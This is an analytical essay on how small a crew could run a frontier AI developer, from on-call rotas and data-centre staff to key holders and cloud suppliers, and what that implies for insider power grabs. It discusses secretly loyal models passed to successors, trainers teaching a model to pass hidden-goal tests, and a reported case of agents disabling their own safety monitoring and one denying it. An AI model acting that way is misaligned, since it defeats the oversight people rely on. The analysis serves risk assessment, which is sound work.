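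Google's minimum for a team at one site is eight engineers, because two people, a primary and a secondary, are on call at any time and nobody may spend more than a quarter of their time on call. For a team split between two distant sites, Google recommends at least six at each, which avoids night shifts but brings the total to twelve. In the staffing model, eight people can handle an escalation rate of about 1.1% at 1,000 incidents a day. A higher rate would require more people, but a lower one would still require eight to fill the on-call rota at one site.

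Google's *On-Call* says escalations need human contacts because most teams have not fully automated their operations. Agents that respond first could reduce the number of people on call and the burden on them, but escalations would still need human contacts. If agents replaced the primary responder and one person backed them up, the minimum staff would fall to four. If calls were so rare that people could accept being on call half the time, it would fall to two. Two people could probably keep up this schedule for six weeks, provided neither fell ill. Over several years they would need holidays and one of them might quit, so four is a more realistic minimum for operating indefinitely.

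That assumes a single rota. A developer with separate specialists for training, serving, weight storage and security would need four rotas, or 32 people by Google's rule. Agents might save the most people here. An engineer who knows little about storage could cover for a storage specialist if an agent supplied the missing knowledge, so one rota of four generalists might replace the 32. The engineers would still have to know enough to recognise a bad suggestion, which is harder outside their own field. If the company kept the rule that two people must approve the most sensitive changes, two would always have to be reachable. That would raise the minimum back to eight people, or four if each were on call half the time.

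A crew with a loose availability target might do without night cover. Suppose that everyone sleeps for the same eight hours and that outages needing a person take two hours to fix. An outage that starts at a random time waits 80 minutes on average for someone to wake up, so it lasts three hours and 20 minutes. A 99% availability target would allow 26 such outages a year, or one every two weeks, while a 99.9% target would allow only two or three. A break-in couldn't wait until morning, because a thief could copy the weights before anyone woke up, so a crew might keep someone on call mainly for security.

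Very quiet shifts can leave engineers out of practice. Google warns that engineers who are out of touch with a system for too long become overconfident or underconfident, and discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. A crew of four with ten incidents a day and an escalation rate of 0.1% would get one case every 100 days, so each member would handle one about every 13 months. By then the agents may have changed much of the system. Google runs regular drills to keep its engineers in practice, and a tiny crew would probably need them even more.

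### Rare, novel and correlated failures

The staffing model is based on a steady stream of unrelated incidents, but the worst incidents arrive together. ByteDance has the same problem with its spare machines. It keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. That is enough about 99% of the time if machines fail independently, but one broken network switch can take out 32 at once.

This problem is worse for people because the escalation rate probably rises when many things break together. Suppose that a normal day brings 1,000 incidents, of which 1% are escalated, and a bad day brings 5,000, of which 10% are escalated. The human work grows 50-fold, from enough for seven people to enough for 350. A small crew couldn't keep up, so it would have to shut down part of the system and let most of the cases wait.

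Tian and colleagues tested agents under this kind of pressure. They introduced about 60 faults in an hour, so about six were active at a time, and called on the agent every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A set of fixed rules with no AI came second. As faults piled up, some agents wrote many more reports but took hardly any more action.

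The test is weak evidence of how well the best agents would do, because Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, spent less than $8 a run and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. The results at different loads are more informative. One simple agent fully handled 17% of faults when a run had only five, 7% when it had ten and none in the full test. The short runs also differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that overlapping faults make agents less reliable.

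Unfamiliar failures are difficult for another reason. Clark and colleagues included 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, and the three strongest agents fully solved only 15% to 28% of them in an environment without unrelated disturbances. Adding such disturbances should have made the problems harder, but one of these agents' scores rose to 49%, so results from 13 problems are clearly unstable. The individual cases are more informative. When a disk returned occasional read errors, every agent attributed the failure to the application, and none proposed checking the disk.

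Another problem was a retry storm. A brief slowdown made requests time out, and the software sent each one again up to 30 times. The repeats kept the system overloaded after the slowdown had ended. Agents found the bad retry settings, but no agent working on this type of failure also identified the shortage of computing capacity that contributed to it. Newer models would probably do better on both problems, but an escalation rate measured on past incidents can't account for new kinds of failure.

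The monitoring can also fail, and then people may not learn that they are needed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them later denied it. A crew that relies on agents to report failures needs at least some checks that those agents cannot change.

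Rare failures matter much less to a crew with an end date. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fault that agents can't handle, and each occurs about once in three years. A crew that runs a developer for six weeks has roughly an even chance of meeting at least one, while a crew that runs it for two years should expect about 13. The six-week crew can also respond crudely, by restoring an old copy of the system and losing whatever has changed since. A crew with no end date has to find the cause, or the fault may return. A bad outage that affected all four functions and lasted more than a day would take perhaps eight people, one for each function in each of two shifts, even if none of them had work to do on an average day.

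## Work that needs hands on site, key holders or outside firms

Escalation rates and on-call rotas cover only work that people can do from a keyboard. However good agents become, someone has to pull a dead server out of its rack, and a cloud company has to keep the building powered and cooled. Some security rules also require one person, or two. All this work is a largely sound reason to doubt that a handful of people could run a frontier developer indefinitely, but a crew that only had to get through six weeks could leave much of it undone.

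### Staff at the data centres

Technicians at the data centre replace failed chips, cables and cooling parts, but many faults don't need a technician. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which a job can restart on the same machines from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. The first kind includes the 23% of ByteDance's failures that a retry resolved, but it made up 73% of failures in a study of a 256-chip cluster. The share that needs a technician is therefore very uncertain. In both cases it is smaller than the share that needs a reset, a repair or a replacement, because an agent can often reset a chip remotely.

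At the largest sites, cables and network parts regularly need repair. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each link between a network card and its switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes. Software can often route around a bad link, but a person eventually has to reseat or swap the part.

Large data centres often employ dozens to a few hundred people once they are running (Skinner 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*). The best-documented AI site is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Its target is 1.2 gigawatts, according to a recruiter's page, Data Center Workers' *Abilene Data Center Jobs*. Quartz (2026) reports that the developers promised at least 57 permanent jobs in return for a tax limit. Crusoe, one of the developers, plans to hire more than 100 technicians, turbine operators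 and maintenance staff. At 1.2 gigawatts, the promised jobs come to about five per 100 megawatts, and Crusoe's planned hires to a little over eight.

Both figures are probably too low. The city's development corporation expects about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, which is 50 per 100 megawatts if that phase draws 200 megawatts. Oracle (2026) expects to hire nearly 8,000 people for its AI sites in four states. Even if those sites reached a combined eight gigawatts, they would employ about 100 people per 100 megawatts. But Oracle's figure covers many more kinds of worker than technicians, and a company that wants towns to welcome its data centres has a reason to quote a high number. Between eight and 50 people per 100 megawatts seems a fair guess for the staff who keep the machines, power and cooling running.

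Only a few of the staff would be replacing servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. If those rates apply to servers, a cluster of 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month. If each repair took two hours, the work would keep three to eight technicians busy. Most of the other staff are probably there to cover shifts and look after power and cooling.

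Hardly any of these people work for the AI developer. The Abilene campus runs on Oracle's cloud (Oracle, 2025), and Crusoe hires its own technicians and turbine operators. Cloud companies also use contractors. Microsoft expected to have 791 employees and contractors in its Texas data centres by the end of 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). OpenAI could therefore shrink to five employees without any technician in Abilene losing a job.

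### How long a cluster would last without repairs

If every technician stopped replacing parts and a fixed share of the working servers failed each month, the share left after *t* months would be (1 − monthly loss) to the power *t*. Two of the rows below use IBM's rates. Another uses the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of chips from 2% to 0.1%. The lower rate is about 3% a month.

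The harshest row is based on Meta's Llama 3 run. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) attributes 78% of the run's interruptions to hardware. That is about 327 hardware failures in 54 days on roughly 2,000 servers. If each failure had permanently disabled an eight-chip server, Meta would have lost about 9% of its servers a month.

| Servers lost each month | Basis | Left after six weeks | Left after one year | Left after two years |
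|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | IBM, low | 97% | 78% | 62% |
| 3% | BlueLM | 96% | 69% | 48% |
| 5% | IBM, high | 93% | 54% | 29% |
| 9% | Meta, every hardware failure permanent | 88% | 33% | 11% |

The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, since many of Meta's hardware failures would have needed only a restart or a reset. Counts of machines out of service can also be too pessimistic. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators also withhold machines that are merely slow or that they don't trust. But failure rates can jump, and in one cluster of 16,000 older chips they varied sevenfold.

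A crew that only runs a model for itself could ignore chip failures for years. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 16 chips with 150 gigabytes each. If the crew started with 100,000 chips and lost them at the highest rate, it would still have about 11,000 after two years, enough to run nearly 700 copies.

Frontier training can tolerate far fewer failures because it needs nearly the whole cluster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a research supercomputer to project that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity to absorb failures. Those spares are meant to fill in while someone repairs the broken machines. Without repairs, at IBM's failure rates, a 5% reserve would run out in four to ten weeks and a 20% reserve in about four to nine months. A crew with a large reserve could perhaps finish one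 training run without repairs, but it would have to start the next on a smaller cluster.

Newer hardware makes this worse because it links dozens of chips so tightly that one failure can impair the whole group. If 1% of chips fail at random, about half of all groups of 72 contain at least one failed chip. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* and *Leto* propose ways to keep training on the chips that still work, so one failure need not mean losing the whole group.

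The table also leaves out equipment that many servers share. A failed pump, transformer or network switch can stop hundreds of machines at once, and there seem to be no good public figures for how often these parts fail at AI sites. The turbine operators may be harder to do without than the people who swap chips, since a site that makes its own electricity loses power if its plant stops. A crew with all its machines in one hall might lose the use of them all in its first week, however reliable its chips are, while a crew with machines at several sites could keep going after losing one.

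### What outside firms could switch off

Developers depend on outside firms to very different degrees. Anthropic gets its computing mainly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to its filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It rents its chips, buildings and power (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Partners will also manage the dedicated data centres that Anthropic is setting up.

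OpenAI has cloud deals with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware lists AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as its chip suppliers and reports that it gets Nvidia's chips mostly through cloud partners. Google DeepMind depends much less on outside firms because its parent company owns the chips it uses. Epoch AI (2026) counts Google among the largest owners of Nvidia's chips, in addition to the chips Google designs itself. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which owns enough chips to rent them to a rival.

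| Outside firm | What it could stop | How soon the developer would feel it | What it could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | machines, network links and accounts | at once | how much capacity is in use, traffic volumes, billing |
| Data-centre operator | power, cooling and repairs in the building | minutes to weeks | which machines are running, who enters |
| Chip maker | new chips, spare parts, software fixes | months | orders and fault reports |
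| Power company | electricity from the grid | at once, unless the site has its own supply | total consumption |

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers make a sudden exit look unlikely. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, gives the terms from the filing. Anthropic has promised Microsoft, Google and Amazon a total of at least $269 billion over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest exits from the SpaceX agreements in April and May 2027, because the 90 days' notice can start only after initial periods that end in January and March.

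A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, though it may owe damages if the contract doesn't allow it. Standard cloud terms let the provider suspend an account over illegal use or a threat to others. If Amazon's managers believed that a few people had taken control of a developer to misuse its models, they would be very unlikely to wait 90 days before cutting it off.

The suppliers would first have to believe it, and they have reasons not to look closely. Anthropic will be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and use its models. Action by one supplier might also not be enough, because Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between clouds and kinds of chip. A crew that needs only a few hundred chips could carry on unless every supplier acted.

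Suppliers' view is similarly limited. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers, who are also competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. Suppliers would probably notice if a large developer stopped serving customers, because traffic into their data centres would collapse. But their meters measure how busy the chips are, and chips draw about as much power whether they are used to plan a coup or to answer customers' questions.

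Running the company also takes money, and where it could come from depends on how long the crew is in charge. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. Six weeks at that rate would cost $4.5 billion, which a company with large cash reserves could cover without any sales. A crew with no end date would need customers and would have to keep making deals. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be terminated. Agents could do most of the drafting and bargaining, but the supplier will want to know which person has the authority to sign.

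### Security steps that call for a person

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, proposed five security levels, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. The report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. At the highest level, several measures involve people directly:

- Someone must supervise everyone who gets physical access to the weights.
- Guards protect the site, and staff regularly inspect devices there.
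- Keys are irrecoverable, so if the holders lose one, no back-up route exists.
- Protection must match what the US government requires for its top-secret intelligence.

Supervised access needs two people in the room. Guarding a single post around the clock takes more than four people, or five with holidays, because a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them. Requiring two holders to be present to use a key makes a very small crew vulnerable to absences. If each holder is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, the key is usable 81% of the time with two holders, 97% with three and 99.6% with four. A two-person rule therefore needs about four people in practice, at least where losing access for a day would be a serious problem.

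No company was near this level when RAND wrote its report, which says reaching it was not yet possible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier developers are between levels two and three. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) has since turned the highest level into a draft standard with ten families of controls, some of which may need a government's help.

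The companies' own frameworks are less strict. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 controls. That phrase doesn't specify whether both parties must be people. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels modelled on RAND's, with higher levels for more capable models.

Agents could lawfully take over most of the work around these steps. They can read access logs, check requests against policy, review code changes and raise alarms. No general US law seems to require a person to approve changes to a company's own servers, so for most approvals company policy is the only limit on using agents.

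The law requires humans in some roles. An agent can't hold a government security clearance, so a developer that had to meet the top-secret standard would need cleared people. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires company directors to be human. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, which normally requires at least three independent directors on the audit committee. US securities law also requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its quarterly reports. One person could hold both posts, so with the three directors, a listed developer would need at least four people, though none of them would need technical skills.

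RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a drastic cut, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A cut like that makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could see what is being done with the model. Good security can therefore shrink this group even if agents never replace anyone.

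### Who belongs in the minimum crew

The minimum crew for indefinite operation includes site technicians, power and cooling operators, guards and key holders, because the stack would eventually stop without them. A developer using 100 megawatts would need about eight to 50 people on site, whoever employs them. At 1.2 gigawatts, it would need at least 100. The claim "five people could run it" can therefore be true only if it counts just the developer's own employees.

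Temporary operation adds far fewer people. Nobody has to replace chips for six weeks, and a crew that switched off most of its machines would need little power and cooling. Keeping one hall running would still take about five people if someone must be there at all hours. They would be doing their ordinary jobs for their ordinary employer, so they add to the crew but not to the minimum coalition. The developer itself would need perhaps two to four key holders and approvers, and the on-call engineers could fill those roles.

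A crew running a frontier AI developer for six weeks would need almost no cloud account managers, chip makers, auditors or independent directors, because it could manage without new chips or signed financial accounts. These people matter mainly because they might notice that something is wrong. Cloud companies matter most because their managers can turn off the machines if they become suspicious. Google DeepMind and xAI lack much of this outside check because their parent companies own so much of the hardware.

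Robots could reduce the work on site, but today's are far from replacing a technician. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). tbreak reports that they are slower than people, struggle with cables on the floor and need someone to open doors for them. One worker guessed that a good cable-swapping robot could replace up to 80% of some workloads.

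New buildings may reduce the need for on-site staff more than better robots would. Microsoft wants self-maintaining data centres where robots clean and install optical fibres. SoftBank has designed a server rack without cables so that robots can swap faulty units, according to Robotics and Automation News. Existing sites will probably need people until their owners replace the cabled racks.

Even with an 80% saving, the need for round-the-clock cover would set a minimum number of staff, as it does for the on-call rota. In the cluster of 100,000 chips, the saving would cut the repair work from as many as eight technicians to fewer than two, but keeping one person on site at all times would still take five. The owner could manage with fewer only by leaving the building empty at night, and then a jammed robot or a leaking pipe would have to wait until morning. Robots therefore probably won't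 allow a handful of people to keep operating indefinitely in 2027. They could do so in the 2030s, at sites built for them, and they would also remove the technicians who might have noticed something odd.

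## How few people would matter for a power grab by insiders

Leaders' need for other people has long limited their power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can ignore an order, engineers can go to the press, and technicians might notice something odd. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work of all these people and obeyed one person, that person could take over a country without persuading anybody.

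They name three conditions that would make such a coup easier. AI might be *singularly loyal*, openly obeying one leader or a small group. It might be *secretly loyal*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people might have *exclusive access* to AI far stronger than anyone else's.

Suppose an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with agents that follow any legal instruction from management. The chief executive tells the agents to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Some years later, an army buys weapons that run on a descendant of that model. If people did the training, several of them would have to write, run or review the code that plants the loyalty, but with agents doing it, no human besides the chief executive has to know.

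The argument assumes AI that can beat top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. The most similar milestone with a published forecast is the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI, though robots good enough to replace soldiers could take longer. Singular and secret loyalty matter much more once governments and armies have put AI in important roles.

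A coup is much more likely if one developer is far ahead, but Davidson and colleagues think the danger is serious even with several leading developers. They also don't assume that anyone has learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. A leader who wrongly believed the AI agents were loyal might still take power and then lose it to them.

They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the leader starts out wanting only somewhat more power, so staff might never face one obvious moment to refuse.

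### From one person to several hundred

Davidson and colleagues write about power grabs by a small group or a single person, but a plot that needs one person differs a great deal from one that needs eight.

With one person, no colleague can refuse, leak the plan or talk the leader out of it. But that person needs both the authority to give orders and the technical access to carry them out, which companies usually keep apart. A chief executive may not have an administrator's password, and an engineer who has one can't dismiss the security team. One person also has to sleep, so AI agents would run everything unsupervised for a third of the day. The only remaining checks would be agents that refuse orders and outsiders who notice the plan, such as a cloud supplier.

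*Two people* who have agreed in advance can satisfy a rule that sensitive changes need two approvals, though the rule would stop either of them acting alone. A leader who can choose the second person will probably choose a friend. The friend could still refuse, but reporting the leader would be harder than in a larger group, because the leader would know at once who had talked.

Adding key holders makes it easier for a plotter among them to find a partner, although anyone the plotter approaches might report it. A two-person rule takes about four holders in practice, to cover absences, so the plotter needs only one of the other three. If each of the three had a 10% chance of agreeing to join, the chance that at least one would is 27%. With nine others, it would be 61%. A company could counter this by alerting all the holders whenever anyone uses a key, so that the plotter would need all of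 them to stay silent.

A rota of about eight engineers, the minimum under Google's staffing rules for one site, adds people who work with the machines and might notice that something is wrong. Two are on call at any time. If they change weekly, a plot that is over within a week has to get past two engineers, while one that lasts four weeks has to get past all eight. But if agents resolve nearly every fault and call a person only once in 100 days, the engineers might rarely look at the machines and so notice very little.

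With *some tens* of people, a company can divide the work among teams that check one another. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of development, even after agents could do it all. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson says the ideal coalition for planting a secret loyalty would include both the people who shape a model's behaviour late in training and the people who test it for hidden goals. But if the trainers can read the testers' code, they can teach the model to pass the tests, so they don't need the testers in the coalition. Keeping the teams' work separate can therefore increase the number of people a plot needs, even if the company hires no one.

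Hundreds of employees have power even if the plotters never approach them, because they can quit together. OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes a line that several employees posted, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman returned later that week.

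The letter is good evidence that staff can overturn a decision at the top of a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that they would stop a power grab. The employees sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. They also had somewhere else to work and powerful people on their side, which an engineer who refuses an order alone does not have. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object.

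The 2023 walkout threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without the employees threatening to leave. The same threat would be weaker once the Automated Coder arrives and a company values its agents more than its engineers. If ten people could keep an existing model running for six weeks, 760 others could resign without stopping it. Hundreds of employees protect against a power grab only while the company needs them or while they can see what it is doing.

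### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple calculation gives a first idea of how much protection each size of group offers. Suppose a leader needs *n* other people to go along, and each of them independently has a chance *q* of refusing or reporting the plan. The chance that nobody does is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for anything like a power grab at an AI developer, so the table uses three guesses.

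| People who must go along | Nobody refuses, if *q* is 2% | If *q* is 10% | If *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 49% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 17% |
| 8 | 85% | 43% | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | almost 0 |

At 10%, a plot that needs five people is more likely than not to meet no resistance, while one that needs 50 will almost certainly meet some. Most of the protection disappears as the group shrinks from a few dozen people to a handful. Shrinking it from 5,000 to 500 makes almost no difference if all of them would have to know.

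The guess for *q* matters as much as the headcount. For a 95% chance that at least one person refuses, the group must have 149 people if *q* is 2%, 29 if it is 10%, and nine if it is 30%. A company could therefore partly make up for a smaller staff by making people more willing to object, such as by adopting the secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation that Davidson and colleagues recommend. But no realistic value of *q* makes a group of two safe. Even at 30%, a leader who needs two other people would meet no refusal about half the time.

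These numbers are also relevant to the disagreement among RAND's experts about how many people should have access to the model weights. If a company cut that group to 20 people and a plotter needed all of them, there would be an 88% chance that someone refused. With a group of five, the chance would fall to 41%.

### How secrets leak

The only widely known attempt to fit numbers of this kind to real cases comes from a different subject. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing could not stay secret. In his model, each person who knows has the same small chance *p* of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak ends the conspiracy. If *N* people know, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

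L = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out:

- the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users
- the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis
- unsound forensic work at the FBI

The estimated chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year ranges from about four to about 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

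Under the model, the risk of a leak gives almost no protection against a small group. Even at the highest leak rate, the chance that at least one of 50 people leaks within a year is 1.2%, and for five people over six weeks it is about one in 7,000. By contrast, if each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing (*q*), the chance that at least one of 50 refuses is 99.5%.

Much of this gap exists because the two calculations describe different stages. The refusal calculation covers people who have just been asked to do something terrible. Grimes's cases involve people who had already been part of a programme for years, many of whom probably thought it was legal or useful. In a power grab, the leader would first have to get everyone to agree, and the group would then have to keep quiet until it was too late to stop them. If the plan takes six weeks, it is far more likely to fail during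 recruitment than afterwards.

Grimes also chose figures that would give low leak rates. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although far fewer must have known about the surveillance. If only 300 knew, the leak rate is 100 times higher. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, but the best-documented part of the scandal concerned 28 hair analysts. Using 28 raises the rate to about 0.4% per person per year. At that rate, fifty people would have an 18% chance of exposure within a year, while five people would still have about a one in 400 chance over six weeks.

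Critics mostly attacked the mathematics. Grimes's original formula let the total chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has leaked stays leaked. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the research flawed, and a commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) pointed out that statisticians had published methods for handling risks that change in 1972. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. He kept his conclusions, which were based on a constant number of conspirators.

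The correction makes no difference for a group of constant size. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* therefore goes too far in claiming that the error throws off the entire model. The corrected model is still odd in another way, because the term in square brackets can never exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have at most a 63% chance of exposure in their first year. This hardly affects groups of five or 50.

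The data are a bigger problem than the formula. There are only three cases, and all of them were exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so the sample probably makes leaks look too likely, while counting whole agencies as conspirators has the opposite effect. Grimes acknowledges both problems, and it isn't clear which bias is larger. His model supports the general idea that small groups keep secrets better, but its leak rates are too uncertain to use for a forecast.

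The corrected version also treats people who leave a conspiracy as unable to expose it. That makes sense if they have died, but a developer that cuts its staff from thousands to a handful creates thousands of former employees who remember what they saw, and some will be angry. Grimes suggests that removing conspirators quickly could cause panic and make leaks more likely. Plotting might therefore be riskier at a company halfway through replacing its staff than at one that finished years ago.

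One leak may also not be enough to stop a plot. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. If it took three objectors, a group of 20 with *q* at 10% would include that many only 32% of the time, and a group of five less than 1% of the time. A leader can dismiss one dissenter as a disgruntled employee, but would find it harder to dismiss three, especially if they came from different teams.

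### Why people don't decide independently

Both calculations assume that each person chooses independently of everyone else. Grimes makes this explicit when he restates the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption is clearly false inside a company, and most of the ways it fails help the plotters.

For one thing, the leader chooses the group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees would refuse, so a randomly chosen person refuses 10% of the time. If the leader can spot four in five of the refusers and leaves them out, only 20 remain among 920 people, and *q* falls to about 2%. This is much easier with a small crew, since a leader can know five people well but not 500. The same selection can happen without any plot, because a company that shrinks to a handful will probably keep the people its leaders trust most, and they are often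 the people least likely to object.

People who work together also tend to share beliefs. A team might agree that a rival developer is about to do something catastrophic, or that its own leader is the only person who can be trusted with powerful AI. Suppose there is an even chance that such a belief takes hold. If it does, each person refuses 1% of the time, and if it doesn't, 19% of the time. The average is still 10%. The chance that nobody refuses rises only from 59% to 65% for five people, but from 0.5% to 30% for 50 people. Shared beliefs therefore add the most risk in the larger groups, which had looked safe.

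Finally, people can refuse to help with a plot only if they know about it. An engineer who is told to reserve 10,000 chips for a confidential project has no particular reason to object, because developers have many confidential projects. If 50 people work on a plot but only three could recognise it, the chance that nobody refuses is 73%. AI agents make it easier to hide a plot from the people working on it, because agents can combine the separate pieces of work, which would otherwise require a person who understood the whole.

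| Assumption, with an average *q* of 10% | Plot goes ahead with 5 people | 20 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Leader leaves out four in five refusers | 90% | 64% | 33% |
| Shared belief takes hold half the time | 65% | 42% | 30% |
| Only three people could recognise the plot | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Stopping it takes three objectors | 99% | 68% | 11% |

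These are illustrations, and a real case would combine several of them. Still, they suggest that a few tens of people offer much weaker protection than they would if each decided independently. The figure might be close to the 0.5% calculated for independent decisions if the fifty people came from separate teams, weren't chosen by the leader, and could see what the machines were doing, but it wouldn't be if they were friends of the founder.

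Dependence can also work against a leader. Engadget reports that about 500 people signed the OpenAI letter at first and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* reports that even Ilya Sutskever, a member of the board that had dismissed Altman, signed. Objecting becomes safer once many colleagues have done it. But this requires people who can talk to one another and a first group willing to go public, and a crew of five is too small for either.

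Agents could refuse too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to reject requests to plant secret loyalties, and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. That would be a valuable check in a company with few staff. But a million copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, so they count as roughly one person. A leader can also privately test how a copy would respond and retrain the model if it refuses, which isn't possible with a human colleague. Agents from several developers would be more independent of each other, provided that the leader could not retrain them all.

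### A few weeks might be enough

The later forecasts of when a tiny crew could run a developer, some in the 2030s, mostly concern running it indefinitely or training its next frontier model. A power grab might require neither. If an existing model is powerful enough, plotters may need to use it for only a few weeks, which is the easiest of the three targets. In that case, the danger could come years before a company could operate without its staff.

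This objection is largely right. The plotters may not need a small crew at first, because they could use the model in secret while thousands of colleagues kept it running. Only the size of the coalition would matter then. The size of the crew would become important if the secret came out, because the staff might leave or try to shut the machines down. Plotters who could then run the model by themselves for six weeks would have little reason to give up.

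Fast AI could do a lot of work in six weeks. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a system thinking ten times as fast as a person, without stopping, does 30 days of human thinking in a day. Over six weeks, each copy would do about three and a half years of work, so 700 copies would do about 2,400 years of work. But faster thinking doesn't speed up construction or bring elections forward, so plans that need factories or votes would gain much less.

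How much time a plot needs depends on the route. Plotters might be able to hack automated weapons that an army already uses, or exploit a political crisis, within weeks. Planting a secret loyalty takes far longer, because they have to train a new frontier model, get governments to buy it, and wait until it controls something important. They would probably have to keep the plot secret for years. Five people could do that more easily than 500, but they would have to wait until five people were enough to train a frontier model.

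Keeping the machines running is therefore unlikely to be the last obstacle. Temporary operation by a handful of people is plausible in 2027, and an AI that could plan better than a country's generals could presumably also restart a failed server. A more worrying possibility is that AI develops some dangerous skills before others. A program can often check whether a hack worked, which makes hacking easier to train than most skills. A model might therefore become superb at hacking while still needing a dozen people to look after its servers. An insider could then attempt a power grab sooner, though with a larger crew.

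### Running a company is not seizing a state

Controlling a developer's computers doesn't give anyone soldiers, courts or tax revenue. Davidson grants in the AXRP interview that company leaders face a higher technical hurdle than a head of state. A president can argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, but a company has to plant loyalties secretly and keep them hidden. Five years later, someone might discover them by running a new kind of test on an old copy of the weights or by looking through the training records.

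Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems, which contractors and officers inspect. Even if every copy of a developer's main model were secretly loyal, it would still have to design or corrupt the specialised systems that control each weapon without any of these people noticing. Davidson thinks this may be impossible. He also knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. A manufacturer would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons and other companies to join the conspiracy. AI could weaken both obstacles, but it hasn't yet.

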